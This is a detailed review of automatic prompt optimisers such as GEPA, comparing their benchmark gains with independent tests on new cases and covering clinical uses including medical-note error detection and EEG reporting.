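GEPA is short for "Genetic-Pareto", and "Pareto" refers to how it chooses the next prompt to improve. It keeps prompts that are the best, or tied for best, on at least one validation case. Always choosing the prompt with the best average can lead to a dead end, because the program keeps refining one approach and loses any useful lesson in a prompt that does worse overall.

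Suppose an optimiser for antibiotic orders has three prompts and four validation cases. Prompt A is the seed. Prompt B adds a rule about kidney function. Prompt C adds a warning about allergies that makes the model withhold the drug from nearly everyone. A score of 1 means the order was right.

| | Healthy patient | Weak kidneys | Penicillin allergy | Very heavy patient | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
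| Prompt A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Prompt B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 75% |
| Prompt C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% |

All three prompts have the top score on at least one case. But B scores higher than A on one case and the same on the rest, so A is redundant and GEPA drops it as a candidate for rewriting. C stays because it is the only prompt that handles the allergy correctly, even though its average is half of A's.

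GEPA then picks B or C at random to rewrite, weighting each by the number of cases it leads. B leads three and C leads one, so B has a three in four chance. A rewrite of C might limit the warning to patients who have an allergy, and a later prompt might combine this with the kidney rule. If the budget ran out now, GEPA would return B, which has the best average.

This rule can also keep a poor prompt because of one lucky answer. If the answer key for a case is wrong, the rule keeps any prompt that reproduces the mistake. Such prompts will rarely be the final choice, but GEPA may spend part of its budget rewriting them.

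Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for selecting which prompts to rewrite by changing only that rule. On four tasks with the small open model Qwen3 8B, the average score rose from 48.8 to 61.3 with GEPA's rule, to 54.9 when the program always rewrote the best prompt so far, and to 54.0 when it kept the best four, as ProTeGi does. About half of GEPA's gain on these tasks therefore depended on which prompts it chose to rewrite, not on reflection itself.

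### GEPA's results

The main experiments used Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini on six tasks:

- HotpotQA, answering questions that need several Wikipedia articles
- IFBench, following precise instructions about the form of an answer
- HoVer, finding the articles needed to check a claim
- PUPA, getting help from an outside model without revealing private details
- AIME-2025, competition mathematics
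- LiveBench-Math, a mixed set of mathematics problems

The competitors included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the model's parameters instead of its prompt, and MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that uses only scores to search for a good combination of instructions and worked examples. The table gives scores on the held-out test sets.

| | Qwen3 8B: seed | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: seed | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
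|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
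| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA improved on the seed prompt in all twelve comparisons. It beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and lost to it on AIME-2025. The 10% average lead over GRPO given in the abstract is correct for the first four tasks in the table, but over all six the lead is about 6 points. Some of the individual leads are tiny. The one on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question out of about 123.

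According to the abstract, GEPA also needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. This number comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs and GRPO used 24,000. But GEPA's full search on that task took 3,593 runs, and a developer can't know which run produced the best prompt until the search is over. Counting every run, GEPA used about 7 times fewer than GRPO on IFBench, and between 3 and 13 times fewer across the six tasks.

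IFBench is also an odd task for measuring efficiency, because neither method improved much on it. GRPO finished a point below the seed prompt, and GEPA finished 1.7 points above it, or about five of the 294 test cases. GEPA's advantage is more convincing on HotpotQA, where it gained 20 points and GRPO gained one. Even there, GEPA's reflector received feedback on which documents were missing, while GRPO received only a score. Agrawal and colleagues consider this the main advantage of learning through language, and it is a real advantage when such feedback exists. The result doesn't show that changing a prompt is generally better than changing a model's parameters.

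The GRPO training adjusted only a small set of added parameters, a common way to save money. The researchers also tried adjusting all the model's parameters on a version of HoVer and found a similar gap. They tried several training settings by hand, but a team that specialised in reinforcement learning might have got better results from 24,000 runs.

The comparison with MIPROv2 is fairer. Several of GEPA's developers had also worked on MIPROv2, so they knew how to run it, and they matched the two budgets to within about 10%. GEPA won all twelve comparisons, by an average of 7.0 points with Qwen3 8B and about 6.5 with GPT-4.1 Mini. The lead of over 10% reported in the abstract describes the best individual tasks. The largest lead, 12 points on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B, was partly due to MIPROv2's prompt doing worse than the seed prompt.

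All six GEPA searches with GPT-4.1 Mini cost only $86 in total. The reflector wrote between 17 and 92 new prompts per task and model, and most of the runs were for scoring prompts on the validation set.

GEPA's prompts also seem to contain more transferable knowledge than OPRO's winning phrase. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The HotpotQA prompt suggests that this is because GEPA writes advice that any model able to follow instructions could use. The seed prompt for the second search was a single line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA's version includes an explanation that the first search usually covers only part of the question, and an instruction to look for the related article that is still missing.

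### How far the developers' comparisons go

A developer who understood the search system could have put much the same explanation in the HotpotQA prompt from the start. The seed prompt left it out, so the 20- and 31-point gains on this task partly reflect a weak starting prompt, as the Self-Refine results did. A comparison with a prompt that an expert had spent an hour on would be more useful to a hospital that already has such a prompt.

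Hand-written prompts are still a serious alternative. *KISS Sorcar* (Sen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that can run GEPA from a single typed request. Sen helped develop GEPA and first built the assistant's underlying software partly to experiment with prompt optimisation, yet tuned the assistant's own instructions by hand. This is one developer's choice, not a test, but it suggests that experience with a system can be a practical substitute for scored cases.

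GEPA's prompts worked better than the seed prompts on held-out cases from these benchmarks, and the large gains on HotpotQA and PUPA are well beyond chance. The ranking of methods is less certain where scores differ by a few points, because the tables give one score per method and task and don't show how much it would vary if the search ran again. The AIME-2025 scores come from only 30 questions, each answered five times.

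The choice of tasks also matters. On HotpotQA, HoVer and IFBench, the scoring program can identify specific errors, such as a missing document or an instruction the answer broke. On PUPA, it only gives separate scores for answer quality and leaks of private details. Agrawal and colleagues describe neither kind of feedback for the two mathematics sets, where GEPA gained 3 to 10 points. A hospital whose scoring program can only report that a prescription differs from the doctor's should probably expect gains closer to the smaller ones.

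Most of the test cases also closely resembled the cases used for optimisation. IFBench is the exception, since its test set contains kinds of instruction absent from the training data. GEPA's gains there were small for both models. A variant that merges prompts from different branches of the search lowered Qwen3 8B's score from 36.9 to 28.2, although it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's from 47.8 to 56.0. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a later test of GEPA, notes the method's assumption that validation gains indicate performance on unseen cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) uses a harder test, keeping whole topics out of the optimisation.

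The results tables also omit regression rates, which a hospital would want to know before replacing a working prompt, particularly for its most dangerous drugs.

One of GEPA's experiments shows how much damage a standing prompt can do. Agrawal and colleagues reversed the scoring so that the optimiser searched for prompts that lowered accuracy while still describing the task correctly. It added a few true but irrelevant remarks about honey, the Nile and how dolphins sleep. On AIME-2025, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model copied the placeholder "<final answer>" from the instructions instead of filling in its result. Nothing in the text looks dangerous, so a pharmacist who approved a rewritten prompt by reading it could easily miss a line like that, whereas running the prompt on old cases would expose it at once.

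## Independent tests of rewritten prompts on new cases

GEPA's developers tested it on benchmarks and seed prompts they had chosen. During 2026, other researchers tried GEPA and similar optimisers on their own tasks. Many of them report both the gain on the validation set and the gain on new cases for each search. The gain on new cases was usually smaller, and sometimes negative.

### How much of the gain remains

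Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, ran the largest of these comparisons. They built nine versions of a search modelled on GEPA, varying the evidence that the reflector reads before it rewrites a prompt. One version showed the reflector only failures, another showed it a mixture of failures and successes, and another showed it no cases. They ran each version once on each of five datasets, for a total of 45 searches. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B both answered the questions and rewrote the prompts. They then tested each winning prompt three times on 98 to 150 new cases.

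*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* applies GEPA to an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. A report with a wrong answer scores 0. Otherwise its reward, up to 1, depends on the quality of its citations, which other models judge. None of the topics in the 500 test tasks appeared in the 24 tasks used for reflection or the 24 used for validation. The first prompt search raised the validation reward by 0.202, from 0.672 to 0.874. On the new topics, the same prompt raised the reward by 0.079 (95% interval 0.051 to 0.107), from 0.702 to 0.781. Two further prompt searches gained 0.290 and 0.147 on validation, and 0.130 and 0.112 on the test.

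Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tested their own optimiser, which uses GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 Mini. They ran one search for each of 19 combinations of model and task, with tasks covering law, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. Seventeen searches returned an edited prompt.

The table shows average gains in percentage points, with the deep-research reward multiplied by 100.

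| Study | Searches | Validation cases | Validation gain | Gain on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Cheng | 45 | 98–150 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* | 3 | 24 | 21.3 | 10.7 |
| Mitra and Mahmud | 17 | 14–32 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Between a third and a half of the validation gain disappeared on new cases. Some loss is expected because of the winner's curse, but it can be much larger. In one experiment by Acharya and colleagues on SST-5, a task of grading the sentiment of film reviews, the chosen prompt scored 59.9% on validation and the seed prompt scored 54.0%. On the test set, the chosen prompt scored 56.3% and the seed prompt 56.2%.

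The deep-research team also considered memorisation as an explanation for their gap. Nearly half of the winning prompt was an answer key that the reflector had copied from the training questions, with their answers and sources. However, the prompt gained only 0.090 on those 24 training questions, about as much as on new topics. The validation tasks covered different topics from the training tasks, so the key is unlikely to have raised the validation score.

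Copying is a bigger danger when the reflector can read the test cases. When Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave it the test cases, accuracy reached 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when they withheld them.

### One dataset can make the average

The averages combine very different results. This is how the nine versions in Zhou and Cheng's experiment did on each dataset, again in percentage points:

| Dataset | Seed prompt's test score | Validation gain | Test gain |
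|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 34.0 | 12.7 | 15.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 62.7 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| GPQA (science) | 65.3 | 4.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 37.6 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| IFBench (instruction following) | 30.0 | 10.7 | 2.9 |

On both mathematics sets, the gain was larger on the test cases than on the validation cases. Choosing a prompt that scored well on validation by luck can't explain this, so the validation and test cases probably differed in difficulty or in how much the new instructions helped. On IFBench, almost three-quarters of the validation gain disappeared on the test cases.

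The version that showed the reflector only failures had the best average accuracy over the five datasets, raising it from 45.9% to 53.9%. Most of the gain came from LiveBench-Math, where accuracy rose from 34.0% to 67.7%. The average gain over the other four datasets was only 1.5 points. On GPQA, the failures-only prompt lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and on HotpotQA the search kept the seed prompt.

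The jump on LiveBench-Math may have come from the model finishing within the length limit and formatting its answers correctly, rather than from getting better at mathematics. The seed prompt was just "Answer the given math question", the questions required particular answer formats, and the scoring program counted any response that hit the length limit as a failure. Zhou and Cheng suggest that the new instructions improved reusable reasoning procedures, but they say that their data don't establish this.

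A few searches also account for much of the average gain in Mitra and Mahmud's study. Of the 17 edited prompts, one gained 26.3 points on a privacy task and another gained 23.8 on IFBench, both for GPT-4.1 Mini. The other 15 gained about 2.5 points on average. Twelve prompts improved on validation, but three of those did worse than the seed prompt on the test, by only one question each.

### Losing to a one-line prompt

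GPQA is the clearest case of an optimiser replacing a good prompt with a worse one. The seed was "Answer the given question", followed by a fixed note on the answer format. Eight of the nine versions in Zhou and Cheng's experiment replaced it with prompts that scored 4.0 to 7.3 points higher on validation but 0.4 to 3.6 points lower on the test. The smaller losses could be noise, and all eight comparisons share a single baseline score, which could have been high by chance. But the ninth version kept the seed, which scored 66.4% when tested separately, slightly above the 65.3% baseline.

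The failures-only prompt lowered accuracy because it broke more right answers than it fixed wrong ones. It fixed 26.4% of the answers that had been wrong and broke 19.6% of those that had been right. At those rates, accuracy rises only if it starts below about 57%, and the seed prompt was already above 65%. On LiveBench-Math, the same method fixed 63.8% of the wrong answers and broke 7.5% of the right ones.

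*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* compares GEPA with SkillOpt on two recent open models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. SkillOpt edits a document of advice, called a skill, that goes in front of the prompt. It keeps an edit only if the score improves on a selection set (its equivalent of a validation set). The researchers also wrote a longer prompt by hand. They tested everything on 500 HotpotQA questions and 250 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. The table shows the change in test score, in percentage points, relative to a one-line prompt.

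| | GEPA | SkillOpt | Hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, DeepSeek | −0.6 | −6.2 | −2.1 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 0.0 | −3.2 | −2.4 |
| MATH-500, DeepSeek | +5.6 | +0.4 | +2.0 |
| MATH-500, Qwen | +7.6 | +3.6 | +4.0 |

GEPA's mathematics gains and SkillOpt's HotpotQA losses remained significant after a correction for testing eight optimised prompts. GEPA's result for Qwen is zero because it returned the seed prompt unchanged, which is sensible when no rewrite is better. The hand-written prompt also made HotpotQA answers worse, so the problem wasn't specific to automatic rewriting. Both models reason at length before answering, and they already gave short, accurate answers with the one-line prompt.

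SkillOpt's result for Qwen on HotpotQA is the most striking reversal in these studies. The score on the 100 selection cases rose from 62.0% to 77.6%, but the edited skill then lowered the test score by 3.2 points. Luck probably does not explain all of this. The one-line prompt scored 82.2% on the test set, so 62.0% is suspiciously low for a starting score on the same kind of question. SkillOpt's starting set-up may have had a fault that the one-line prompt lacked, and the edit may have fixed it.

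The cause of the loss is easier to see with DeepSeek. SkillOpt accepted one of 20 edits, which gained 0.8 points on the selection set. The edit added an instruction to include attached qualifiers, such as "8,211 at the 2010 census" where the answer key has only "8,211". Some answers in the selection set included such phrases, but most in the test set apparently did not, and the score penalises extra words. A person might well prefer the longer answer, but the score, like ROUGE-1 in ImpressionGPT, measures wording as well as correctness.

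### A 28-point loss that may be an artefact

*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports the largest loss, but the size of that loss is doubtful. Singh wrote a new implementation of GEPA and ran it five times with GPT-4o mini, using 30 hard arithmetic problems for training and 50 for testing. The optimised prompts averaged 34.0% on the test, compared with 62.4% for the unoptimised seed prompt and 70.0% for a fixed prompt that gave a structured method for solving such problems. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting, because the reflector wrote advice that suited the training problems but misled the model on others.

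However, the same seed prompt scored only about 33% on the training problems. If its true accuracy were 62%, the chance of scoring that low on 30 problems would be roughly one in a thousand. Either the training problems were much harder, or the program ran or scored the model differently in the two settings. GEPA's 34.0% is close to the training scores, which ranged from 33% to 40% in the one search that Singh reports in detail. The optimised prompts may have gone through the stricter set-up while the seed prompt did not. If so, much of the 28-point loss would be measurement error.

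Singh's comparison with MIPROv2 doesn't have this problem, because it compares the same system before and after optimisation. A standard template that makes the model reason step by step scored 71.1%, and MIPROv2's optimised version scored 68.9%. That difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the optimiser had no measurable effect. Singh concludes that with so little data, the choice of starting template matters more than the choice of optimiser. The scores of two unoptimised prompts, 62.4% for the plain instruction and 70.0% for the structured prompt, support that conclusion better than GEPA's score does.

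### What the new prompt changed

Scores on new cases can rise for reasons other than better reasoning. The two-model study checked every mathematics problem on which DeepSeek's result changed after GEPA rewrote the prompt. Eighteen answers went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had reached its output limit with the one-line prompt before giving a readable answer. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically correct but in the wrong format, such as "106" instead of "106°". The researchers found no case where the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics.

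This is still useful if another program has to read the answer. But a developer could have got much of the same benefit by raising the output limit and stating the format. The researchers didn't run the same check for Qwen, where 22 wrong answers became right and three right answers became wrong, so its larger gain might come partly from better reasoning.

The deep-research agent improved mainly in its citations. On 200 of the test tasks, the share of citations whose source supported the claim rose from about 53% to 62%, while the score for correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. Across all 500 test tasks, 287 reports scored higher with the new prompt, 147 scored lower and 66 scored the same.

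Mitra and Mahmud looked more closely at how rewritten prompts fix some answers and break others. One task was to decide whether a piece of evidence counts as hearsay under US law. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the optimiser replaced a one-sentence instruction with a six-step decision procedure. Validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, or from 19 to 24 right answers out of 25. On 49 new cases, the procedure fixed seven answers and broke six, so the total rose only from 35 right answers to 36. The regression rate, which is the share of previously right answers that became wrong, was 6 out of 35, or 17%.

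For GPT-4o mini on the same task, the new prompt fixed eight answers and broke nine. On the privacy task, it fixed ten of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers and broke none. Some of these changes may not be due to the prompt, since a model can give different answers when the same prompt runs twice. Still, more than a quarter of the hearsay answers switched between right and wrong while average accuracy barely changed.

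When the optimiser was told which answers its last edit had fixed or broken, its edits changed fewer answers, but test accuracy fell by about as much as without this information. Of ten further searches on the hearsay task with GPT-4o mini, five gave the optimiser the information. In those five, an average of 3.1 of the 25 training answers switched between right and wrong in each round, compared with 5.2 in the other five. Test accuracy fell by 5.3 points with the information and 5.7 points without it.

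### Running the same search again

Those ten searches also show that a single search is weak evidence. The original run for the same model and task had lost only two points, less than half the average loss in the repeats. The repeats all started from the same first rewrite, so searches that generated their own first rewrites might have differed even more.

Chance affects a prompt optimiser's search because the optimiser draws random cases, the reflector words its advice differently each time, and one lucky validation score can redirect the rest of the search. All three deep-research searches produced clear gains on new topics, but validation overstated the gains by 0.034 to 0.160, depending on the search. A developer therefore can't measure the overstatement once and subtract it from later validation scores.

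*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* reports a repeat of both the optimisation and the test for Qwen. Three of the four resulting prompts and skills were different the second time. SkillOpt's HotpotQA skill scored 81.8% in the first run, almost level with the one-line prompt, and 78.9% in the second. GEPA's mathematics gain was 4.8 points in the first run and 7.6 in the second, but server failures in the first run affected 40 answers with the one-line prompt and 26 with GEPA's prompt. After seeing both runs, the researchers chose the second as their main result because it had fewer technical problems.

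*SPEAR* (2026) introduces another prompt optimiser and compares it with GEPA over seven searches per task, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the reference labels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. SPEAR's average had a standard error of 0.013 on the easiest task. On two harder ones, the standard errors were 0.044 and 0.067, so individual searches typically differed from the average by about 0.12 and 0.18. A single search could easily reverse the ranking of two methods on those tasks. In a separate test on 65 held-out job advertisements or similar records from a hiring system, SPEAR's prompts did better than GEPA's on two labels but worse on a third, the type of employment, where SPEAR's scored 0.377 and GEPA's scored 0.691.

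More searching can also make the outcome less predictable. In one variant of Singh's system, the average test score rose from 39.3% to 55.6% when the optimiser wrote five candidates per round instead of three, but the standard deviation between searches rose from 4.7 to 17.5 points. Only three searches used five candidates, so the 17.5-point figure is very rough.

Zhou and Cheng tested every final prompt three times but ran each search only once. Some noise remained even with three tests, since copies of the unchanged seed prompt differed from its original score by up to 1.3 points. Their experiment therefore shows how widely results vary between datasets better than it shows which of nine kinds of evidence is best.

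### Instructions that agents write for themselves

Many coding agents now read a file of instructions, often called AGENTS.md, when they start work on a software project. The file describes the project and its tools, and agent developers offer commands that make the agent write it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such files help. Four agents, running on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, attempted 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had already written a file.

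Files written by the agents lowered the share of solved tasks by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and 2 points on the second. Neither loss was statistically significant, but the files raised costs by 20% and 23%. Files written by developers raised the share by 2.4 points, which could also be due to chance. In a direct comparison, they did significantly better than the agents' files (p = 0.038). Each agent attempted each task only once per condition.

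The agents generally followed the instructions. They explored more of the project and ran more tests, which explains the extra cost, but this didn't help them solve more tasks. Overviews of the project were particularly unhelpful. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out agent-written files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements missing from the project's other documents.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects for skills, which are folders of instructions, examples and sometimes code for a type of task. The benchmark has 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity, and each agent attempted each task three times. Contributors supplied skills drawn from public sources or their own expertise. In another condition, the agent wrote its own skills, then attempted the task using only those. The table gives the percentage of attempts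 that passed.

| Agent and model | No skills | Agent's own skills | Contributors' skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

These models can clearly use good instructions, so the problem is in writing them. Li and colleagues examined the records and found three causes for the losses of 8 to 12 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes writing them took effort away from the task, and sometimes the skills contained confidently stated mistakes that the agent then followed. The first two causes concern how the test and the software worked, so the losses don't measure the quality of the advice alone.

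The measured benefit of the contributors' skills may also be somewhat overstated, because the benchmark's makers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, describes results from an earlier version of the benchmark with different agents. In those results, the agents' own skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points on average, while the contributors' skills made results worse on 16 of 84 tasks, by up to 39.3 points. The survey links these losses to skills that introduced conflicting advice on tasks the model already handled well.

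Neither experiment tests learning from failure, because the agents wrote their instructions before attempting the task. No program checked whether the instructions raised scores before the agents adopted them. The closest equivalent in Zhou and Cheng's experiment is the reflector that rewrote prompts without seeing any cases. Its winning prompts gained an average of 1.4 points on the test. When the program also tried each rewrite on three cases and discarded those that brought no improvement, the average gain rose to 4.5 points. The agents' instruction files and skills might have done better with a similar check.

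### Which gains carried over

That result also raises doubts about how much the reflector learns from examples. A reflector that saw a random mixture of right and wrong answers gained 3.6 points on average, slightly less than the one that saw no examples but had its rewrites checked. A reflector that saw only failures gained more, but mainly because of LiveBench-Math. Chen, Wang and Chen (2026) found something similar in *AdaGEPA*. Picking cases for reflection by difficulty and repeated failure often improved the early candidates, but did not consistently improve the best validation score at the end of the search.

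The content of the feedback on each case seems to matter more. The deep-research team compared a version of GEPA whose feedback identified each fault, such as a broken link or a source that didn't support the claim, with one whose feedback gave only the total score. On 120 new tasks, the score rose by 0.075 with detailed feedback and fell by 0.021 with the total score alone. Each result is the average of only two searches, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but this is the only one of these studies that changed the detail of the feedback and kept the rest of the system the same.

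The larger gains also came on tasks where one general instruction could prevent many errors. The deep-research prompt told the agent to open each cited page and check that it supported the claim. The mathematics prompts specified how to finish and format an answer, and the privacy prompts told the model to replace personal details with general descriptions. GPQA's science questions offer less scope for this, because a model that doesn't know the relevant chemistry needs a different fact for each question. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a similar limit to prompt optimisation for models that check whether citations are real. The smaller models still flagged many genuine citations and didn't perform as well as the best models.

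A weak seed prompt also leaves more room for improvement than a good one. Before the main HotpotQA experiment in the two-model study, the researchers started both optimisers from a carefully written prompt. GEPA ran for almost ten hours and returned the prompt unchanged, and SkillOpt rejected all 20 of its proposed edits. They then switched to a one-line seed so that the optimisers would have more to improve.

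It is less clear whether a person could have written the successful prompts without a search. The deep-research team tested a prompt they call a hand-written recipe, which recovered 0.047 of a 0.083 gain on 100 new tasks, or about 57%. But they made it by deleting the answer key and two worked examples from GEPA's winning prompt, so its rules came from the search. The interval for the recipe's gain (−0.011 to 0.106) also includes zero. A fairer test would give an expert the same 24 training tasks and feedback, but not the optimised prompt.

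All three deep-research searches improved performance on hundreds of new tasks using only 24 validation tasks, whereas GPQA had 150 validation questions and every edited prompt did worse on the test. A larger validation set makes the choice between candidates more accurate, but it can't help if none of them is better than the seed. It is therefore important for a hospital to keep its current prompt in the comparison until the end and to test it alongside the winner on held-out cases.

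## Clinical tests of rewritten prompts

Medical text may be a harder test for a rewritten prompt than benchmark questions, because note styles vary between hospitals and errors are much rarer on a ward than in most test sets. Several teams have run GEPA and similar optimisers on medical tasks and tested the resulting prompts on held-out cases.

### Finding errors in medical notes

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* applied GEPA to a task in which a model reads a clinical note and decides whether it contains a medical error, such as a wrong diagnosis or treatment. Each note has at most one error. In one example, a test shows high activity of an enzyme involved in making uric acid, but the note gives the diagnosis as homocystinuria when it should be gout.

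The notes come from MEDEC, a benchmark with two parts. One contains scenarios adapted from medical exam questions, with 2,189 for training, 574 for validation and 597 for testing. The other contains real notes from University of Washington hospitals, including 328 for testing. People inserted the errors in both parts. GEPA's reflector learned from the exam-based training notes, with feedback that included the wrong sentence and its correction. The optimiser used no Washington notes, so results on them show whether a prompt also works on real hospital writing. The table gives the percentage of test notes judged correctly before and after optimisation.

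| Model | Exam-based notes | Washington notes | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.0 → 81.6 | 57.6 → 72.9 | 66.9 → 78.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.2 → 70.0 | 53.4 → 67.1 | 57.8 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63.5 → 67.3 | 55.3 → 70.1 | 60.6 → 68.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58.5 → 61.5 | 53.7 → 65.9 | 56.8 → 63.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 55.2 → 64.2 | 53.0 → 57.6 | 54.4 → 61.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54.8 → 52.1 | 52.2 → 50.3 | 53.9 → 51.5 |
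| Qwen3 0.6B | 51.1 → 52.1 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 51.3 → 51.4 |

GPT-5's overall gain of 11.6 points on 925 notes is far too large to be chance. It raises the model's score to between those of the two doctors in the original benchmark paper, who scored 79.6% and 71.6%. GPT-5 and three of the Qwen models gained more on the Washington notes than on the exam-based ones. One would expect the opposite if the prompts had merely become tailored to the exam material.

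The likely reason is that the new prompts mainly changed how readily the models reported an error. With the original prompt, Qwen3 32B wrongly flagged 76.2% of the correct exam-based notes. Among 1,000 ward notes, 50 of which contained an error, that rate would produce 724 false alarms. GPT-5's new prompt includes instructions to be conservative and accept reasonable variations in practice, along with some medical facts, such as the usual cause of infection in a particular heart valve. After optimisation, GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors. Accuracy counts both mistakes equally, but a hospital might consider one worse than the other.

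Advice about when to raise an alarm should work in any hospital, but the paper does not compare the optimised prompt with one that only adds a sentence about being conservative. GPT-5 also started from an unusually low score on the Washington notes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.9% on them with the original prompt, almost matching GPT-5's score after optimisation.

The two smallest models gained nothing overall, and both did worse on the Washington notes. They had started close to the 50% expected from guessing, so they probably lacked the medical knowledge that the instructions relied on. The 1.7B model's overall loss was about 22 notes, which could be chance. The original prompts' scores are averages of three runs, but the paper gives only a single score for each optimised prompt, with no measure of spread.

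### An agent that reports on brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *ERIA* (Sameh, Kuruppu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes a report on a whole recording. Its language model, Qwen3.8-27B, calls tools that identify sleep stages, look for possible seizures and check signal quality, then combines their results rather than reading the signal directly. A hospital can run the system on its own computers.

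GEPA rewrote only the prompt's instructions for choosing tools and interpreting their results. The team used 200 recordings with reports by epilepsy specialists: 50 for feedback, 50 for validation and 100 for testing. A separate model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each generated report with the specialist's in seven areas, such as background activity and seizures, and gave no, half or full credit for each. A report that was partly right in every area would score 0.5 overall.

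The average validation score rose from 0.510 to 0.628, though part of that gain could be luck because of the winner's curse. The score on the test recordings rose from 0.505 to 0.602, so about four-fifths of the validation gain remained. That is a larger share than in most of the non-medical studies, but it comes from a single search.

The model that scored the test reports also wrote the feedback that guided GEPA, so the new prompt could be tailored to that model's scoring. Testing on fresh recordings can't rule this out. EEG specialists didn't rate the reports, and Sameh and colleagues acknowledge that this review is still needed. The specialists' original reports may also omit findings that the agent correctly mentions.

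The agent's behaviour did change in a medically sensible way. On the validation recordings, it made an average of 46.8 tool calls per case, up from 33.7. It checked for sleep in the early, middle and late parts of 98% of recordings, up from 40%. These checks are useful because slow brain waves are normal in a drowsy patient but can be a sign of disease in one who is awake.

GEPA also added an instruction to look for sleep spindles and other brief waveforms, which none of the agent's tools can detect. The researchers left the instruction in for the test because removing it after seeing the results would have made the test less fair. In a hospital, it could lead the agent to comment on waveforms it can't detect. Someone who knew the tools could catch this by reading the prompt.

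The new prompt made little difference on EEG tasks outside its own. On a benchmark of 90 ten-second segments, multiple-choice accuracy stayed at 71.1%, the ROUGE-1 score for descriptions fell from 30.7 to 30.2, and a model's rating of the agent's answers in conversation rose from 3.60 to 3.87. On a second benchmark, of general EEG analysis, the score rose from 85.9 to 86.9. Sameh and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that the improvement largely transfers. A more cautious reading is that the new prompt brought little benefit or harm outside its own task. Much of its advice couldn't apply to the ten-second segments, which have no long stretches of sleep and waking to compare.

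### Repeated searches on medical images

*Prompt Triage* (Singhvi, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how much the outcome varies between searches. The researchers tested ten open vision-language models, which read images as well as text, on five medical tasks. They tried four optimisers, including GEPA, MIPROv2 and SIMBA, which adds advice and examples after comparing better and worse attempts. They ran each search three times, with a different set of 500 training cases each time.

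The table gives the average score over the ten models, out of 100. Scoring rules differ between tasks, so only scores in the same row are comparable. The averages are calculated from the individual models' scores, because the paper's own averages for the optimisers don't match those scores.

| Task | Test cases | Original prompt | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about radiology images | 451 | 41.8 | 46.1 | 46.9 |
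| Classifying endoscopy images | 1,586 | 16.8 | 21.3 | 24.3 |
| Finding abnormalities on chest X-rays | 265 | 18.2 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| Classifying skin tone | 104 | 31.3 | 66.0 | 73.5 |
| Diagnosing skin disease | 104 | 12.9 | 24.9 | 27.4 |

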